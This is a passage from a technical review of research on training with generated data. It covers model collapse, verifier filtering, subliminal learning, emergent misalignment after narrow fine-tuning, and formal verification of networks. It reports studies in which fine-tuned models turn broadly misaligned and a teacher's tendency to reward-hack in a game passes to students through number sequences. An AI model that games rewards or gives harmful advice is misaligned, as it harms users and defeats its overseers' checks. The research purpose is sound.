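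When each model trained only on text generated by the previous one, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original data, the loss of quality was minor. The generated text gradually became more predictable and less varied, which a reader would probably not notice. Later models also made more obvious errors, producing some passages that the first model would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

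The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of sampling alone because it generated text with beam search, which favours highly probable continuations and so removes unusual wording in every generation.

Whether results like these count as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any increase in error, while others require the error to grow without limit. One group of researchers reported collapse when an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, but another group read the same graph as evidence that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the worst forecasts unrealistically assume developers delete all their old data after each generation, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

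### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to them. The core of their proof works for a model that estimates a single average. Let w_i be the estimate after generation i, and let each generation produce one new batch of data. The average of batch i is w_{i−1} + e_i, where e_i is a fresh random error. If the new batch replaces the old data, then

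w_i = w_{i−1} + e_i.

If the data accumulate, the i − 1 earlier batches already have an average of w_{i−1}, so

w_i = ((i − 1) w_{i−1} + w_{i−1} + e_i) / i = w_{i−1} + e_i / i.

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After k generations of replacement, the expected squared error is k times that of the first model. With accumulation, the factor is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the factor is 100 with replacement and 1.63 with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same result for linear regression with many weights.

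Enlarging the dataset each generation does not always keep the error bounded if all the data comes from the latest model. If generation i trains on i new batches, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which has no upper limit, although it takes over 12,000 generations to reach 10. Consistent with this, simulations in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) that used only generated data ended in total collapse when the dataset grew in proportion to the generation number, but the error stayed bounded when the dataset grew with the square of that number.

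Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss for every model, while accumulating them kept it the same or lowered it. For a generator of face images, the error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when they were replaced, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) gives theoretical examples of families of distributions for which models collapse rapidly even though the data accumulate.

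Fresh real data help more than a fixed original set. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) returns to the normal distribution and adds some new real data to every generation. The fit approaches the true distribution with any fixed share of real data, however small, and even if that share shrinks slowly towards zero. If less than half of each batch is generated, the mean converges at the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, convergence slows as the generated share rises, so identifying and removing generated data is still worthwhile.

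*Context Collapse* (2026) seems to contradict this. It cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The results probably differ because the types of error differ. In the normal example, each generation adds new random errors, which partly cancel. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) examines real inputs labelled by a biased teacher, whose errors are systematic. For example, if the true model is y = wx with w = 1, and a teacher that uses w = 2 labels 0.1% of the examples, the fitted w tends to 1.001 as the dataset grows. Improvement stops, but the remaining error is only 0.001.

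### Filtering by a verifier

Developers usually filter generated data before training on it, keeping only what a verifier accepts. The verifier may be a person, a program or another model. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that a model got worse after training on its own unfiltered code, but improved after training on code that had passed its own checks.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, in linear regression, a verifier that rejects data far from its own estimate pulls the model towards that estimate over many rounds. If the true value is 1, the verifier's estimate is 1.1 and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate, a model that starts at 0.95 moves to 1.025, then to 1.0625, and eventually approaches 1.1. Its error falls from 0.05 to 0.025 in the first round, which would lead a developer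 who saw only that round to conclude that the method works, but then rises towards 0.1.

Yi and colleagues found early gains in experiments too. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. They had trained the verifier on 60,000 real digits. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of difference from real images (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

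*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains why filtering can turn mixed errors into systematic ones. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, 2.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. But the verifier cannot detect any of these remaining errors, so another round with the same verifier will not remove them. The same applies to a person who checks data by reading it.

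Checking only final answers can let false steps into the next model's training data. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 but has the correct final answer, 45. A filter that checks only final answers keeps this solution, while a program that recalculates every step rejects it.

Even with good filtering, repeated self-training brings diminishing returns. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained for two rounds on its own verified solutions improved each time, but the second gain was about a quarter of the first on easier problems and about half on harder ones.

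### Subliminal learning

Some traits pass from teacher to student through data that show no visible trace of them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
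2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a student on these replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the training data, because it consisted only of numbers.

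A network with two weights, a and b, shows how a student trained only on a teacher's number scores can also change how it scores wolves. Suppose the network's score for a certain number is a + b and its score for wolves is b. A developer raises b by 0.2 in the teacher, which raises both scores by 0.2. The student starts from the original weights and learns to match only the teacher's number score. Gradient descent raises a and b by 0.1 each, so the student's score for wolves also rises by 0.1. If the student's score for wolves were −b instead, the same training would lower that score by 0.1.

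A shared starting point matters for transfer between models. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, Qwen students named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4% before.

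Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters and measured the probability that each student gave to the teacher's favourite animal. Control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student's probability exceeded that of every control student, and how much it rose in those cases.

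| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller than 0.8 points. A few runs gained much more, up to 61.1 points.

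Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of extra weights and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. The effect also depended on context. Students trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in only about 13% of answers when tested without it. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia after training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential.

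The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher tended to hack in a game-playing task. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes.

Statistical checks can reveal some of what a human reader would miss. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these scrambled sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect, so comparing number frequencies with those of an unmodified model might expose a biased teacher. In OLMo, they kept only 5 to 36%, so most of the signal lay elsewhere, perhaps in the order of the numbers. A developer therefore also needs a record of which model generated a dataset and what instructions or fine-tuning that model had received.

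In some forms of distillation, the training text comes from a source other than the teacher. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each next token. The teacher's preference for an animal still passed to the students, although the researchers had screened the text for the animal's name and related words. Transfer dropped sharply when they also excluded animal names from the probabilities, but some remained when the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how an auditor can identify such traits from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

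## How wrong answers in one field change behaviour in others

Subliminal learning changes a model's answers on subjects that its training data never mention, and visible errors in the data can do the same. When researchers fine-tune a language model on bad answers in one narrow field, it sometimes starts to give harmful answers in unrelated fields. They call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means in conflict with human values.

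### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and reported it in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Every answer contained code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. After this training, the model's answers to unrelated questions included praise for Nazis, false statements of fact and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

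A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives misalignment rates of 20% on eight questions and 6% on 48. Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 questions in advance but, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% rate is therefore the fairer estimate.

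Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the request said it was for a course on computer security. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the effect, since the same code could be a harmful or a helpful answer depending on the request.

Training a model on bad advice has a stronger effect than training it on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while none of the matching sets of correct answers did. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on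 harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17 to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with 0 to 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields. Each percentage is based on about 240 answers, so 0.4% is a single answer.

### Wrong answers with nothing harmful in them

Developers rarely train on harmful advice deliberately, and a content filter can catch much of it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong* whether answers that are merely wrong have the same effect. They used questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports.

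The researchers told Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to answer incorrectly and then rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. They removed the instructions before fine-tuning the model on its own wrong answers. The table gives examples that a smaller model produced in the same way.

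| Level | 90% of half of 240 (correct: 108) | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | 324 | London |
| 5 | 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

The levels in mathematics measure how bad the reasoning is, not how far the number is from the correct answer. The level 1 solution sets up the problem correctly and makes a mistake only at the end.

The share of the model's answers to unrelated questions that were misaligned rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the worst. Misalignment also rose as the errors got worse in the other three fields. Scores on a general knowledge test mostly held up, so the misalignment was not simply a general loss of ability.

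Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between what the model writes and what it still represents as true. Before fine-tuning, they measured the probability the model gave to the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. The lower this probability, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation above 0.8 in every field. After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers when it answered freely but still favoured the correct ones in the multiple-choice test.

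This experiment alone cannot establish the cause, because answers that are more wrong are also more absurd and less like ordinary text. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain part of this difference, because it classed absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers.

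### One false fact, taught in two ways

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model. From 20 candidates they chose 12 facts that the model clearly represented as true. For each fact they had the model write three sets of answers:

- The true set stated the fact correctly.
- For the "instructed" set, they told the model to answer incorrectly on the basis of a false claim, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false.
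- For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the false claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be the case.

Again, the researchers removed these instructions before training. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, to score how strongly the trained model represented statements as true. The gap between the probe's scores for the true and false versions of a fact measures how much of the original knowledge the model kept.

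After training on the instructed sets, all the models stated the falsehood, but those that retained more of their original knowledge were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96, excluding a fact about Pluto that caused more misalignment than the probe suggested. The immersive sets taught the same falsehoods but caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on one set of test questions and for 11 on another, where a fact about mitochondria gave a tie. The difference was tiny for some facts.

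This is better evidence for the conflict explanation, since both sets contain the same false claim. It is still not conclusive, because the sets differ in wording and the model had been told to answer incorrectly when it wrote the instructed answers. A trace of that instruction could have passed into the training data, as in subliminal learning.

Screening tools did not reveal which set would do more harm. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact set, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. The same tools flagged 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

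Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Researchers find them by comparing activations under opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. Both kinds of false data scored higher than the true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their scores were similar, so the vectors could be used to tell false data from true data but not to predict how much damage the false data would cause.

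### A character learned in pre-training

The conflict explanation does not account for why the misaligned answers so often resemble those of a villain. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trace this resemblance to characters in the pre-training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

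On this account, fine-tuning strengthens the feature because such a character would plausibly give the bad advice in the training data. The model then also adopts the character's other habits.

Gradient descent can spread what a model learns in one field to others, as in the two-weight example of subliminal learning. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is s + m, where s affects every field and m affects only medicine. Training that raises the total by 1 raises s and m by 0.5 each. If the bad data cover four fields, the data from all four raise s, but only one field's data raise each field's own weight, so s rises by 0.8 and each field's own weight by 0.2. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four fields increased broad misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

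Nadaf also found evidence that the shared part exists before fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious. The differences in the model's internal values lay in similar directions for four unrelated fields, and these directions overlapped 657 times as much as expected by chance. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it is not yet a practical remedy.

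Vetter and colleagues caused misalignment by strengthening a single feature. In the largest of their four models, this made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different harmful dataset. It ranked their attention heads, the parallel units within self-attention layers, and found that three of the top five were in the same places in every copy.

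However, misalignment does not seem to have a single direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions in Olmo, a model with 32 billion parameters, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions produced by medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues had also found ten features that could control misalignment, so a single evil character is probably too simple an explanation.

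### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest for prompts similar to the training data. They collected 822 requests from real users that could be given a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model on these requests and on the training prompts, and recorded its internal values. They measured each request's distance from the training prompts as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the values recorded for that request and the average for the training prompts.

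After fine-tuning, the requests closest to the training data tended to get the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a request's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07), so it did not come from the requests alone.

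The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single request. Li and colleagues first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests at similar distances, which removes much of the variation. They also report the result for the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

The form of the data matters as well as the content. When Li and colleagues presented the same material as code rather than as advice, it caused on average about half as much misalignment. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they are closer to training data written as advice. Merely instructing the original models to act evil gave no consistent relationship with distance, with correlations ranging from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another.

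A model can pass a general test and still fail on questions that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

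Diluting bad data with good data, a common remedy, has limited value. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate was 22.3% when the questions included an instruction to put the answer in a code template.

Another remedy is further training on good data. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% in 35 steps, each on four examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment could still appear after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation if the prompt contained cues related to code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first saw a similarly fast recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice. The safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths,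 most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the data but adds a statement to the training prompts that makes those answers acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that this statement can later trigger misalignment, as can similar statements with the opposite meaning. Betley's control, in which users requested insecure code for a security course, has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on that data gave misaligned answers when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose. All three remedies still lower the overall rate of misalignment, but a lack of misaligned answers to standard questions does not show that they have worked.

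### Overtraining and models that resist

Schreiber and Goldstein propose that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the version trained on secure code when completing 240 unfinished sentences.

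Only 2 of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more met it with only one seed. The effect of insecure code generally grew with model size (correlation 0.67). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, as insecure code lowered alignment in all four large models it tested.

The 12 models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 steps, and by then the model had acquired 93% of the skill. Stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the skill across the seven runs with misalignment, and at least 90% in five of them. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three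 quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

"Safe" here means that the test found no significant difference, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Given prompts designed to bring out misalignment, one of the two susceptible models behaved much the same whether or not the researchers had stopped its training early.

Early stopping also failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average before they had acquired 40% of the skill, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the skill. This is partly because the test questions are about harm and safety, which is close to what the models learn from the medical data. The figure of 2 in 12 therefore applies to insecure code and should not reassure anyone training on bad advice.

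In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that, in most of their runs, a lower loss on the bad data went with more misalignment elsewhere, which is further evidence that the amount of learning matters. They also trained models on human answers from a chemistry forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself.

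The original control result does not always reproduce. In Nadaf's model, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the control, an educational version of that code. Without such a control, researchers studying a smaller model could easily mistake general damage from fine-tuning for an effect of the bad code.

### Which bad examples do the damage

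Some examples in a dataset of bad advice may do far more harm than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using OLMo 3 7B and 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Training the model on all of them made about 45% of its answers misaligned.

One study used influence functions to rank the training examples by their estimated effect on a set of the misaligned model's own answers, weighted by how harmful the answers were. It then trained new models on selected parts of the data, with 12 runs for each selection. One selection of 5% of the examples, about 295, gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% gave 20%. A random 5% led to slightly more misalignment than the full set.

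Removing examples had a smaller effect. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. A developer who deleted only the most influential fifth of such a dataset would still have a badly misaligned model.

The ranking partly reflects how well the model learns the narrow task from each example. The model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time after training on only the 20% least influential examples, compared with about 95% after training on the full set. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such traits worked less well than selecting them by influence.

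The scores did not carry over well to other models. For career and educational advice, two models' rankings were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas repeated runs of the same model agreed at 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor therefore cannot rank the data with one model and rely on that ranking for another.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between insecure code and the harmful answers that follow from it. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

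### How much could be predicted before training

Betley and colleagues did not expect their result, but a developer today could predict parts of it. Large models are at greater risk than small ones, and training on wrong advice is riskier than training on flawed code. The distance measure needs only the original model and the training prompts, and it roughly ranks kinds of request by how bad the answers will be.

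Distance does not work as a predictor for small changes in wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions or added random tokens to them, the harmfulness of the answers sometimes changed a great deal. The correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. They found a direction in the original model's internal values that predicted these changes better, but they had to fit it to the answers of a model that was already misaligned. Zhang and colleagues used the internal values before fine-tuning to explain 20 to 50% of the variation in scores between questions, but they too needed scores from the fine-tuned model to build the predictor.

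Nadaf calculated the first step of fine-tuning without carrying it out, to predict how much probability would shift from an aligned answer to a misaligned one on each question. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.77 to 0.80, even 375 steps later. But most of this correlation arose because some questions' answers move more easily than others under any training, so the method is better at identifying vulnerable questions than dangerous datasets.

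The overall amount of misalignment is harder to predict. Within each field, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could use the dishonesty vector to roughly rank datasets by wrongness before training. Across all 20 datasets, however, its correlation with the resulting misalignment was only 0.05. The machiavellianism vector had a correlation of 0.78, but they learned this only after training on all the datasets. Influence scores can't be used to predict misalignment before training either, because they require answers from a misaligned model. To find out how much harm a new dataset does, a developer still has to fine-tune a model on it and test the result, including with questions that resemble the training data.

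## What formal verification proves about a trained network

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for infinitely many inputs at once, while testing a fine-tuned model only shows how it behaves on the prompts in the test. The property must be one that someone can write as a formula, and so far verification has worked only on networks far smaller than current language models.

### Properties and verifiers

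A property has the form

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a condition ψ.

For example, X might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 2/255 in each colour value, and ψ might require "dog" to get the highest score. This kind of property is called local robustness, and it rules out adversarial examples near that one photograph. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that it is the most widely studied kind.

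A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving that none exists is harder, because the proof has to cover every input in X.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if, given enough time, it reports every true property as true. Neither guarantee is enough on its own, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

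### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units,

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b),

where a and b lie between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that y is never negative.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values for each unit in turn. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives y a lowest value of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest value of 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't show whether y can be negative.

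y cannot reach −1, because a + b would have to be 0, which requires a = 0, while a − b was 1, which requires a = 1. Interval bounds allow this combination because they treat the two units as if they had separate inputs.

Splitting the problem on the sign of a − b solves it:

- If a is at least b, the second unit passes its input on unchanged, and y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.
- If a is less than b, the second unit gives 0, and y = a + b, which is at least 0.

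Every permitted pair of inputs falls under one of the two cases, so the property holds for all of them.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU unit's total x can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. If the total is always positive or always negative, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation.

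In the example, a + b is never negative, so the first unit's output is exactly a + b. For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (a − b + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≥ a + b − (a − b + 1)/2 = a/2 + 3b/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This is better than −1 but still doesn't prove the property.

CROWN works backwards from the output of a deep network, replacing each undecided unit with its linear limits, until it has a linear formula in the original inputs. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes λ by gradient ascent to tighten the limits. Interval bounds take less computation but can become very loose in deep networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the inner units of a network with six layers of 256 units, its output bounds moved by up to 792.

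If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit and recalculates the bounds separately for the "on" and "off" cases. It drops a case once the bounds prove the property there, and splits the remaining cases again. With k undecided units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for 10 units and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Usually the bounds settle many cases long before every unit is fixed. The verifier α,β-CROWN calculates bounds for thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

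A verifier can instead split the ranges of the inputs, which suits networks with few inputs. This would not finish the proof above. On the square where a and b both run from 0 to s, the linear lower bound on y is −s/2. Smaller squares bring the bound arbitrarily close to 0, but it stays below 0 on the square that contains a = b = 0. Splitting on the unit removes the error because ReLU is linear on each side of 0.

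### Why no fast method is known

The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that deciding whether a counterexample to a given property of a ReLU network exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method that always found one when it existed would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". One way to do the translation is to let each input lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true) and add up two kinds of penalty:

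- x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.
- ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) is 0 if the example clause is true and 1 if it is false, provided the inputs are 0 or 1.

The total is 0 only if the inputs solve the puzzle, so proving that the output is positive for every input amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Because verification is NP-complete, even better tools may be unable to avoid checking the 2ᵏ cases on the hardest problems. A particular trained network may still be easy to verify.

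Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe verification for smooth units such as the sigmoid as at least as hard as for ReLU, and its exact difficulty as an open question. The formal result they cite on smooth units concerns training, not verification. In practice, splitting a smooth curve reduces the approximation error but does not remove it, because each piece is still curved.

Self-attention in transformers multiplies tokens' values by weights that also depend on the input, so verification must also handle products of two varying quantities. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on pq at p = q = ½ are 0 and ½, while the true value is ¼. Transformers with ReLU layers are also no easier to verify in general than ordinary ReLU networks with residual connections, at least without normalisation, because a transformer whose attention layers contribute nothing is such a network.

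### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives verifiers the same problems on cloud computers of equal cost. In the latest competition, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The previous year, eight teams entered and the main track had 16 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

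α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets. "Unsolved" means it gave no answer within the time limit, which was 100 seconds per problem for several sets.

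| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
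| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the mix of problems, since almost a third came from the tiny sentence classifiers. But the designers of several sets had removed the easy cases. For CIFAR-100, they left out images for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness, so the figure of 127 in 200 does not apply to images in general.

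The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, by far the largest network, but left 77 problems unsolved for vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided.

The original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

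Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. The organisers used networks trained this way for one set of problems. One of them correctly classified 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of 8/255 for 35.49%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scored 75.28% under attacks of the same size, but that figure is only an upper limit on its robustness. No attack of that size can lower the 35.49%, provided the proofs are sound.

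### Wrong results from verifiers

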